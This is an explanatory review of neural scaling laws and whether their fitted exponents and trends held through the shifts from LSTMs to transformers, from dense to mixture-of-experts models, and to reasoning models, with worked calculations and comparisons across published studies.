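# Which empirical regularities survived past transitions in deep learning

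## The regularities and the three transitions

A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a neural network's performance to resources such as the network's size, the amount of training data or the number of arithmetic operations. Researchers fit the equation on small models and use it to predict how well a large one will perform. Forecasters also plot past models by date, draw a line through them and extend it. Both methods rely on a regularity, a measured relation that has held so far. *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023) dates the modern study of scaling laws to 2017, when Joel Hestness and colleagues measured how error falls with more training data in several domains.

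Since about the same year, language models have gone through three transitions. Transformers replaced recurrent networks, sparse models replaced many dense ones, and developers began to use compute for reinforcement learning and long answers as well as for pretraining. A line fitted before one of these transitions describes models that hardly any frontier developer still builds, and only measurement can show whether it also describes their successors.

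### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, often billions of them) to make that token slightly more probable.

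Loss is the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. The error on each token is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, with the minus sign dropped. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives loss in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A model that always puts a probability of one half on the right token has a loss of 0.69, and one that always puts one tenth on it has a loss of 2.30.

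Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training or running a model. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters during training takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this estimate with a full count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within about 10 percent.

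### The power law

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. Increasing N or D does not reduce it. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, which remains even if the network is perfectly trained. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. The exponents a and b set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow, and the constants A and B set their scale. The sum of the two terms is the reducible loss.

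Villalobos traces the practice of adding a size term and a data term to earlier work by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues. The equation is still useful in practice, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits it with the same five unknowns.

The values Hoffmann and colleagues first published are best avoided in a worked example. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 data points from the original plots and found that the published curve did not fit them, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting software stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

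For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the size term is 0.357 and the data term is 0.356, so the reducible loss is 0.713 and the total loss is 2.530. Making the model ten times larger with the same data shrinks the size term by a factor of 10^0.3478, or about 2.2, to 0.160, which is 45 percent of its original value. The reducible loss falls 28 percent, to 0.516, but the total loss falls only 8 percent, to 2.333. Another tenfold increase in size would again leave 45 percent of the size term, but it would cut the reducible loss by only 17 percent, because by then most of what remains is the data term. If the data also grows tenfold with the first increase in size, the reducible loss falls to 0.314, at a hundred times the original compute.

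The power law covers only the middle of a longer curve, which according to Villalobos starts near the loss of random guessing and ends in a plateau at the floor. An exponent also has to be interpreted together with its equation. Kaplan and colleagues used a simpler equation without a floor, in which the whole loss falls as a power of N, and got an exponent of 0.076. Much of the gap between 0.076 and 0.3478 arises because the first exponent describes the whole loss and the second describes only part of it, so the gap exaggerates the disagreement about how much larger models help.

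### The three transitions

The first transition began in June 2017. Until then the standard language models were recurrent networks, mainly the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary from each position to the next. Each position has to wait for the one before it, so the work within one text cannot run in parallel, and information from far back must be preserved through hundreds of steps. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence. In its architecture, the transformer, every position draws directly on other positions through attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the text itself. The number of sequential steps no longer grows with the length of the text, which suits chips that run many operations in parallel. On English-to-German translation, the larger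 transformer in the paper beat a combination of several recurrent models from Google with about an eighth of the training compute. This comparison was at one size, so it doesn't show how the advantage changes with scale. By 2022, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, the largest dense transformers, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, had passed 500 billion parameters.

The second transition, from dense to sparse models, began years before sparse models were widely used. In January 2017, five months before the transformer, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, placed a "mixture of experts" between two LSTM layers. The experts are small networks arranged in parallel. For each token, a gate scores the experts, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The number of parameters can therefore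 grow into the billions while the computation per token barely changes. The gate tends to select the same few experts, which then train faster and are selected even more often, so training needs an added penalty to spread the load. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, traces the idea into transformers, first at Google and then in openly released models, with Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2. Wide use began with these open models around 2024, though this date relies on developers who publish their architectures, and several of the largest do not. Models have since become much sparser. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Its gate selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two more experts process every token, as *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes.

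The third transition changed where compute is used but left the architecture largely unchanged. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counts it among the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes this skill to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and rewards for good results make the behaviour that produced them more likely. Pretraining, the long phase of learning to predict text, still comes first, but developers now also use compute for reinforcement learning and for inference, when the finished model reasons through each task. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a process that combines these stages. DeepSeek pretrained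 its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, then trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, with reinforcement learning as the last step for each, and finally trained one model to imitate them all. Users can choose how much reasoning effort the model applies.

### What it means for a regularity to survive

"Did the scaling law survive the transition?" runs four questions together, and the answers can differ.

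The question of form is whether the same equation still fits, even if its numbers change. This can be hard to answer because a transition can make the meaning of the symbols unclear. A dense model has one parameter count, N, but a sparse model has both a total count and an active count, which covers only the parameters used for one token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. Under the shortcut 6 × N × D, its pretraining compute is about 10^25 FLOP using the active count and some 33 times higher using the total. The active count is clearly the right one for compute, but the right one for loss is not obvious, since the experts not used for one token store knowledge needed for another. The third transition also makes the left side of the equation unclear. Researchers usually score reasoning models by pass rate, the share of test problems solved, which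 cannot follow a rising power law forever because it stops at 100 percent.

Researchers often make an old scaling law fit new models by adding a variable. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) collects scaling laws from more than 50 studies, including some with a variable for the number of experts or the number of attempts at a problem. A law that fits only with the extra variable has survived in a weaker sense. It may describe the new models very well, but nobody could have used the old version to predict them.

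The next question is whether the exponent stays the same. A power law for reducible loss is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the exponent is the line's steepness. If the exponent changes, a forecast from the old line becomes less accurate the further it extends.

The constants set the height of the line. When only a constant changes, the old forecast is off by the same factor at every scale, so one good measurement can correct it, though the factor may be large. With the exponent of 0.3478 from the worked example, a new method that halved A would shrink the size term as much as making the model 7.3 times larger. Constants are also the part of a scaling law least likely to carry over to a new setup. Kaplan and colleagues warn that theirs depend on how text is split into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. Experiments don't measure constants precisely either. Besiroglu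 and colleagues estimate B at 2085, with a standard error of 1293. If a constant changes after a transition, the change may be real or may only reflect an imprecise fit.

The last question is whether the trend over time keeps its slope. A scaling law does not include time, so using it to forecast a given year requires an assumption about how fast compute will grow.

An invented example shows how the form can survive while the forecast fails. Suppose reducible loss is 0.8/C^0.10 in an old architecture and 1/C^0.15 in a new one, where C is training compute in arbitrary units. The last column gives the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the new architecture reduces the compute needed to match the old one's loss.

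| Compute C | Old architecture | New architecture | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 107 |

Both architectures follow exact power laws, so the form carried over. But a forecaster who had only the old architecture's power law would expect a reducible loss of 0.25 to take about 113,000 units of compute, while the new architecture needs only about 10,300. If the largest training runs grow tenfold every two years, they reach that loss about two years earlier than forecast. Small experiments would not have revealed this, because the new architecture performs worse at one unit of compute, and a laboratory that tested only at that size would have dropped it.

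The same pair of lines shows why a trend over time must be checked separately. If compute grows at a steady rate, switching to the new architecture makes the yearly fall in reducible loss 50% steeper on a logarithmic scale. If the growth rate of compute drops by a third at the same time, the two changes cancel exactly. A plot of loss against date would then keep the same slope, even though both underlying regularities had changed.

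### Five regularities behind the forecasts

The power law describes how loss changes with scale. The evidence for it comes from controlled experiments in which one team trains many models under the same conditions and varies only their size, data or architecture.

The same experiments also show a second regularity in how best to split a compute budget between model size and data. With compute fixed, more parameters mean fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where shifting a little more compute from one to the other no longer reduces it, which happens when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. In the worked example the two sides are 0.124 and 0.130, so 20 tokens per parameter is close to compute-optimal for that model. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed about how the best ratio changes as budgets grow, which depends on the exponents.

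Growth of training compute, measured as how many times more FLOP the largest training runs use each year, depends on money, chips and electricity at least as much as on how networks learn. A new architecture could slow this growth by making extra scale less useful, or speed it up by running better on existing chips.

Algorithmic efficiency is the rate at which better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance, and its natural unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes a typical case, in which the sparse model DeepSeek-V3 became the best openly available pretrained model of its time with about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best. Epoch AI highlights three technical changes behind this result, including one in the design of the experts. The two models also differ in data and tuning, so sparsity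 alone does not explain the factor of ten.

Forecasters often multiply the growth of compute by the growth of efficiency. If, in round numbers, runs use four times more compute each year and new methods cut the compute needed to a third, models should improve as if compute had grown twelvefold. This works only when the gain from a new method is the same at every scale. In the invented table, the gain ranges from 0.11 to 107, so there is no single figure to multiply by. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress that includes such scale-dependent improvements holds only for the amount of compute at which it was measured.

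The fifth regularity is the trend in capability over time, which forecasters use most directly because it measures what models can do. A single benchmark tracks this trend poorly because strong models soon score near 100 percent and the line goes flat. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining results from many benchmarks, easy and hard, to place models on a common scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, instead reports a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Neither measure is defined in terms of compute. A straight line in either one reflects the combined effect of everything developers changed between releases, including the architecture and the training method, and it can stay straight through a transition in which all the underlying equations had to be refitted.

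## Controlled comparisons of recurrent networks and transformers

To test directly whether the exponent stayed the same in the move from recurrent networks to transformers, researchers can train both at many sizes on the same data, fit a line to each and compare the slopes. Few teams did this for language models before 2025. The older evidence comes partly from speech and translation, and some of it concerns a different exponent from the one forecasters need.

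### Evidence from 2017 to 2022

The belief that architecture does not change the scaling exponent, which describes how fast loss falls with more data, goes back to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). For word prediction, the team trained two-layer and four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which have a different structure. The training sets ranged from 0.1 to 40 percent of a billion-word collection, and for each one the team searched for the model size with the lowest loss. All the architectures had the same exponent, 0.0656, to within 1 percent. The four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5 percent worse than the two-layer ones but improved at the same rate. Two speech recognisers also shared an exponent, 0.299. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture lowers the loss without making it fall faster with more data,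 so researchers could compare architectures on small datasets with less compute.

That conclusion went further than the experiment. Every language model in it was recurrent, so it did not test what happens when attention replaces recurrence. Its exponents also describe how loss falls with data, and two architectures with the same data exponent can have different compute exponents. The best model size grew as the 0.69 power of the data for two-layer LSTMs and as the 0.78 power for four-layer ones. If training compute is proportional to size times data, the shared data exponent of 0.0656 gives a compute exponent of 0.0656/1.69, or 0.0388, for the two-layer models and 0.0656/1.78, or 0.0369, for the four-layer ones, which is a small difference.

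In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens, and plotted loss against the number of parameters. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a stretch but fell behind on later ones. This fits the LSTM's reliance on a fixed-size running summary. The transformer's advantage therefore depends on the length of the stretches, which later experiments set anywhere from 128 to 16,384 tokens.

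The first clear difference in slope came from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained networks to predict the next stretch of sound, using 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands and queries. The input and output parts were the same in every network, and the middle layers were either LSTM or transformer layers. Along the frontier of best loss for each amount of compute, reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. Halving the reducible loss therefore took 63.5 times as much compute with LSTMs and 33.7 times as much with transformers. The irreducible loss was 0.306 for both, which suggests that it depends on the data and not on the architecture. At small sizes, the LSTMs were better.

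A year later, *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found contrary evidence in translation. It trained models of about 300 million parameters on 1 million to 512 million English–German sentence pairs. One design was a full encoder-decoder transformer. Another, widely used in industry, had a transformer to read the source sentence and an LSTM to write the translation. A third used only the decoder half of a transformer. A single data exponent, 0.285, fitted all three. The fitted constants imply that the hybrid needs about 8 percent more data than the full transformer to reach the same loss, as long as data and not model size is the bottleneck.

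This is weaker evidence for a universal exponent than it looks, because half of the hybrid is a transformer. Bansal and colleagues also fitted one shared exponent to all the designs and judged the fit good, which is a looser test than fitting each design separately. They warn that the result may not hold for very different architectures.

The speech and translation results can both be right, because one concerns compute and the other data. In the equation L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, the best split of compute makes N^a grow in proportion to D^b. Since N × D is proportional to compute, reducible loss then falls as a power of compute, with exponent ab/(a + b). This exponent is 0.178 with the corrected values from the previous section, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. An architecture with the same b but an a of only 0.20 would have an exponent of 0.129. So an LSTM could improve as fast as a transformer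 with extra text and still fall further behind as compute grows, because it gains less from extra parameters.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained about 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. None was an LSTM, but the results show how much architecture can change the slope of pretraining performance against compute. The standard transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54, and a version with gated layers had 0.49. Designs that replaced attention had much shallower slopes, with 0.32 for a convolutional network and 0.25 for the Performer, whose computation, like a recurrent network's, grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

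The ranking changed with scale too. The smallest Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the smallest standard transformer, 2.45 against 2.47. At the largest size it had the higher loss, 1.55 against 1.49. These slopes are rough because they rest on three to five sizes per architecture. Every model also trained for the same number of steps regardless of size, so the lines do not show the lowest possible loss for each amount of compute.

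### Why unequal exponents make the gain grow

Suppose the reducible loss of an old architecture is k/C^p and that of a new one is m/C^q, where C is training compute. A new model trained with compute C has a reducible loss of m/C^q. To match it, the old architecture needs an amount of compute, C_old, that satisfies

k/C_old^p = m/C^q

and therefore

C_old = (k/m)^(1/p) × C^(q/p)

The compute-equivalent gain is C_old divided by C:

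gain = (k/m)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute as long as both power laws hold. In the previous section's invented example, q/p − 1 was 0.5, so the gain grew as the square root of compute. With the exponents from the speech experiment, q/p − 1 is 0.18, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.5.

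How fast the gain grows depends only on the ratio of the exponents, so a small error in either exponent compounds over a long extrapolation. The constants k and m determine where the lines cross.

The gain can also be written in terms of R, the reducible loss that both architectures reach. It is proportional to (1/R)^(1/p − 1/q), so researchers can compare gains reported at different loss levels.

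### LSTMs and transformers on web text

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison for language models to investigate a discrepancy. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 in roughly a decade, but small experiments showed no reduction of that size.

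Gundlach and colleagues first replaced the modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones, one at a time. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from normalising the signal before each block instead of after it. A modern optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of encoding word positions 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function 1.17-fold. The schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, made a difference of less than 5 percent.

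The combined gain from these changes was smaller than the product of their individual gains. Four changes that should together have given a 3.55-fold gain gave 1.33-fold. All the changes tested, including the switch from an LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain instead of the expected 21.7-fold. Even with generous estimates from other studies for sparse models, better data and better tokenizers, the total gain at this scale stayed below 100-fold.

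If small experiments could not account for the progress, perhaps some of the gains grew with scale. To test this, the team compared four configurations:

- The modern transformer uses current components.
- The retro transformer returns the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule to roughly their original form.
- The LSTM has one layer and mostly follows a strong recipe from 2017.
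- The Kaplan transformer exists only on paper. It is the retro transformer with a calculated penalty for splitting compute between size and data by Kaplan's rule.

The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. All were trained on the same web text in sequences of 128 tokens. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual compute-optimal amount, so that every run would reach the frontier. For each architecture, the team tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, in short runs with 5 percent of a compute-optimal token budget. They used the results to fit a curve that gives the best learning rate for any size. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a power law to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

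A power law describes the LSTM's frontier well, as it does the transformers', but the exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. The floor seems to be about the same across architectures, since separate fits for the LSTM and both transformers put it close to 1.9.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, so the gap grew by a factor of 3.7. The formula above predicts a factor of 3.6, which is 3.4/2.5 raised to the power 1/0.067 − 1/0.093 = 4.17. This agreement doesn't independently confirm the formula, because both published gaps come from the same two fitted lines. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves instead, the 7.9-fold gap shrank to 5.9-fold.

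The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. Switching the optimiser hardly changed the slope either. So replacing recurrence changed the exponent, while later refinements to the transformer mostly changed the constant. Tay and colleagues similarly found that designs close to the standard transformer kept most of its slope.

### Extending the lines to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the compute of notable models in 2023. There the whole set of changes since the LSTM is worth a factor of 3,360:

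| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Kaplan transformer | 352-fold |
| Better split of compute between size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale, including an assumed 2-fold for sparse models | 2.6-fold |

The factors multiply, so the team measured each one's share of the total in logarithms. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total, and the move away from the LSTM alone makes up 72 percent. At 10^16 FLOP, the combined progress is only about 20-fold. If this is right, a laboratory with a large compute budget gained far more from the same published methods than one with a small budget.

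The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. The earlier work is also an uncertain benchmark for the transformer's contribution. *Algorithmic progress in language models* derives a gain of about 7-fold from 230 published models, 103 of them transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues cite it for a 60-fold gain. Their own lines give about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

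### Progress depends on the reference model

When gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of sparse transformers that introduces no new algorithms after the first model. The models differ only in compute, which grows at its historical rate. Their efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of a dense transformer.

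This can lead a forecaster to count the same improvement twice. With exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, ten times more compute raises the transformer's gain over the LSTM by a factor of 2.4, so the transformer improves as if an LSTM had received 24 times more compute. Under the LSTM's scaling law, that 24-fold increase lowers reducible loss by 19 percent, the same reduction that the transformer's own law gives for the actual tenfold increase. But a forecaster who puts the 24-fold increase into the transformer's law gets 26 percent, because the better slope is counted in both the efficiency rate and the exponent.

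An efficiency gain of 63 percent a year that comes entirely from larger training runs would fall to zero if those runs stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion and add that limits on compute would also make methods whose advantage depends on scale harder to discover, since that advantage may be small or even negative in tests that use little compute.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

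The largest transformer in the experiment used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, estimated with the 6 × N × D shortcut. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, and the formula multiplies the gain by about 70 between the two. Most of the estimated gain therefore comes from a compute range in which the study trained no LSTMs. Even the 29-fold figure seems to need some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP and the LSTM's fitted line reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 only at roughly 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

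The total is therefore unstable. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the 3,360-fold total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The statistical margins on the exponents are much narrower, at most 0.001, but they cover only the fit, not the effects of tuning and data. In an earlier abstract for the ICML machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues reported a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The share that depends on scale barely changed between the two estimates, from close to 90 percent to 88, and it stays above half throughout the 25 percent range.

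It is also unclear whether the LSTM was tuned well enough for a fair comparison. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each size but took most other settings from the 2017 recipe. When they departed from that recipe by turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, the loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that an extensive search for better settings at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling, and that the field needed years to find good settings for transformers.

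Using a single layer is defensible at the sizes tested, because two-layer LSTMs did worse at every scale and had a lower exponent. The choice is harder to justify at larger scales. Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs for speech worked best with one layer for every 256 units of width, which would mean eight layers for an LSTM 2,048 units wide. The extrapolation to 2023 describes a huge single-layer network that an engineer would have had little reason to build.

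The models were also so small that vocabulary vectors took up a large share of their parameters. The tokenizer has 50,257 tokens, and a model stores one vector for each. In the largest LSTM, which is 384 units wide, these vectors account for 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters. That leaves about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer, whereas the largest transformer has about 16 million parameters outside the vocabulary. Enlarging the LSTMs therefore mostly added vocabulary parameters, which may account for part of their shallow slope. Kaplan and colleagues had found that including such vectors in the parameter count obscures how loss depends on size.

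During training, the LSTM's error signal reached back only 32 tokens, which makes longer dependencies harder to learn and probably widened the gap between the LSTM and the transformer. But sequences of 128 tokens contain little distant text for attention to use. Longer sequences might have widened the gap further, given what Kaplan and colleagues saw at later positions.

The direction of the result is better supported than its size. Transformers also had a steeper line in the speech experiment, which used a different kind of data, a different measure of loss and LSTMs with more than one layer. But the exponents differ by a factor of 1.18 for speech and 1.39 for web text. Over five orders of magnitude in compute, a ratio of 1.18 would multiply the gain by about 8, and a ratio of 1.39 would multiply it by nearly 90.

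### A recurrent network with nearly the same slope

If recurrence caused the shallow slope, newer recurrent networks should have it too. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested one, the xLSTM, on a much larger scale in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM that can process a whole training text in parallel and alternates its recurrent layers with the kind of feedforward layers transformers use. The team trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers modelled on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained with 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The top of that range exceeds the budget to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate.

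The slopes were almost equal. Beck and colleagues fitted a separate line for each ratio of tokens to parameters. At 22 tokens per parameter, near the compute-optimal ratio, the exponent was 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. At 550 tokens per parameter, it was 0.047 and 0.049. These exponents describe the whole loss and not the reducible loss, so only the ratio within each experiment can be compared with the other studies. That ratio sets how fast the transformer's gain changes with compute:

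| Experiment | Recurrent exponent | Transformer exponent | Change in the transformer's gain per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droppo and Elibol, LSTM on speech | 0.167 | 0.197 | × 1.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, one-layer LSTM on web text | 0.067 | 0.093 | × 2.4 |
| Beck and colleagues, xLSTM on web text, 22 tokens per parameter | 0.047 | 0.050 | × 1.2 |

The change is between 1.05 and 1.10 at the other token-to-parameter ratios for which Beck and colleagues give both exponents. The transformer's line is slightly steeper in every case, so the transformer might overtake the xLSTM at some larger scale, but the published exponents differ by only one to three units in their last digit. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every amount of compute tested.

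Most of the xLSTM's advantage comes from the amount of compute that attention needs. This grows with the square of the text's length, while the compute for the xLSTM's recurrent layers grows only in proportion to the length. Beck and colleagues counted this compute in full, mostly with texts of 8,192 tokens. When they plotted the loss of compute-optimal models against model size, xLSTMs and transformers fell close to one shared line. A parameter is thus about equally useful in either architecture, and the xLSTM does better because the same compute can train a larger model. The advantage grew when the team lengthened the texts to 16,384 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the old LSTM, by contrast, was worse than a transformer of the same size wherever there was much earlier text to use.

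This makes it unlikely that recurrence itself flattens the slope. The more probable cause is the old LSTM's particular design or the way researchers trained it. Beck and colleagues describe two studies from 2024 that support this view. In one, other linear-time architectures scaled about as well as transformers, and in the other, hybrids of the two kinds did better than transformers alone. The details of each design still matter, because the Performer is also linear-time and had a poor slope in the experiments of Tay and colleagues.

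The xLSTM result also has weaknesses. Beck and colleagues developed the architecture themselves, and several of them work at a company, NXAI, as well as at a university. They compared it only with a standard dense transformer, and only by loss. Tay and colleagues found that architectures with good pretraining loss can do badly on later tasks, and average loss could miss a fixed-size memory's failures on tasks that depend on one detail from thousands of tokens earlier. Neither team trained all three architectures under the same conditions. Gundlach and colleagues left out the xLSTM because they wanted a baseline from before the transformer, and Beck and colleagues left out the old LSTM. An experiment with all three, at the scale of the xLSTM study and with equal effort on tuning, would show how much of the gap between 0.067 and 0.093 comes from the LSTM's design and how much comes from using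 very small, lightly tuned models as the baseline.

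## Scaling laws refitted for sparse models

Sparse models kept the transformer's attention layers but changed its feedforward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. This made the dense scaling law ambiguous, which the move away from recurrence had not done, because the law's single symbol for model size could now mean either total or active parameters. Researchers have fitted a series of new equations since 2022, and the second reversed the main prediction of the first.

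### How a mixture-of-experts layer routes a token

A transformer represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The gate, or router, of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer multiplies this vector by a learned matrix to get one score per expert. The layer runs the top-scoring experts, weights their outputs by the scores, and adds the results. Each MoE layer selects experts separately, so two tokens can take quite different paths through the model.

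The router learns through the weights it assigns to the chosen experts' outputs. It cannot learn directly from the choice of expert, because that choice is all-or-nothing and training works through small adjustments. If a chosen expert's output was useful, training raises that expert's weight, which also makes the router more likely to choose it for similar tokens.

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) uses models in which a block of width w has 4w² attention parameters and 9w² parameters in each expert, and each token uses one expert. With eight experts, the block has 76w² parameters in total, of which 13w² are active for any one token. The total is 5.8 times the active count, not 8 times, because all tokens share the attention parameters.

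The predicted loss depends heavily on which count is used. With the size exponent of 0.3478 from the corrected Hoffmann fit, the size term for this block would be only 54 percent as large with the total count as with the active count.

### The first law and its cutoff

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 transformers with up to 512 experts and 200 billion total parameters. They tried three kinds of router. One learned its scores and then balanced the load across experts, one assigned each token to an expert by a fixed rule, and one learned by reinforcement learning. The same equation fitted all three, with different constants:

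log L = a log N_act + b log X' + c × log N_act × log X' + d

N_act is the number of active parameters. X' is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off when there are very few or very many. L is the total loss, with no separate term for a floor, as in Kaplan's law. For dense models, the equation reduces to that law. The team's dense models gave an exponent of 0.078, close to Kaplan's 0.076.

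The term with c describes how the benefit of experts changes with model size. For the best router, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009, so the loss is proportional to X' raised to the power −0.108 + 0.009 × log N_act, with logarithms to base 10. By this formula, 64 experts lower the loss by about 14 percent at 10 million active parameters, 9 percent at 1 billion and 3 percent at 100 billion. The benefit reaches zero at 1 trillion, where log N_act equals 0.108/0.009, or 12. With unrounded constants, Clark and colleagues put this cutoff at 937 billion. For the other two routers, it was about 85 billion.

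Clark and colleagues tested the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The typical error in the logarithm of the loss was 0.0058 for the best router, compared with 0.0080 for an equation without the c term or the levelling-off. The equation therefore describes the models in the experiment well, but this does not test its predictions for larger ones. They recommended routing only for models of up to 1.3 billion active parameters, about one seven-hundredth of the cutoff.

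They had also trained every model on 130 billion tokens, regardless of its size. They warned that the constants held only for that many tokens and that the cutoff would probably rise with more.

### Varying the length of training

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the amount of text from 16 billion to 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of the experts. An expert had usually been as large as the feedforward layer it replaced. Splitting each expert into G smaller ones and sending each token to G of them leaves both parameter counts unchanged but gives the router many more combinations to choose from. The team calls G the granularity and fitted this law, with E as the floor:

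L = E + (A + g/G^γ)/N_total^a + B/D^b

The law is the dense equation plus a size term that shrinks as granularity rises. It omits the number of experts because the team kept the experts' total size at 64 times that of one ordinary feedforward layer. The fit used more than 100 runs with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters and had a typical error of 0.015. When the team refitted the law without the best fifth of the models, it predicted those models' losses with a typical error of 0.019.

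Contrary to Clark's prediction, the advantage of sparse models grows with compute. If each model has the best size, training length and granularity for its budget, a sparse model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense one trained with 20 times as much. Above 10^25 FLOP, the dense model needs more than 40 times as much.

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the earlier cutoff to training every model on the same amount of text. Larger models are then more undertrained, which they say hurts sparse models more than dense ones. Changing the training length did change the conclusion, but their own constants do not reproduce the cutoff. At 130 billion tokens, the data term is 0.72 for sparse models and 1.04 for dense ones, and at equal active size the size terms never differ enough to reverse this. Their law therefore predicts that sparse models do better at every size, even at Clark's training length.

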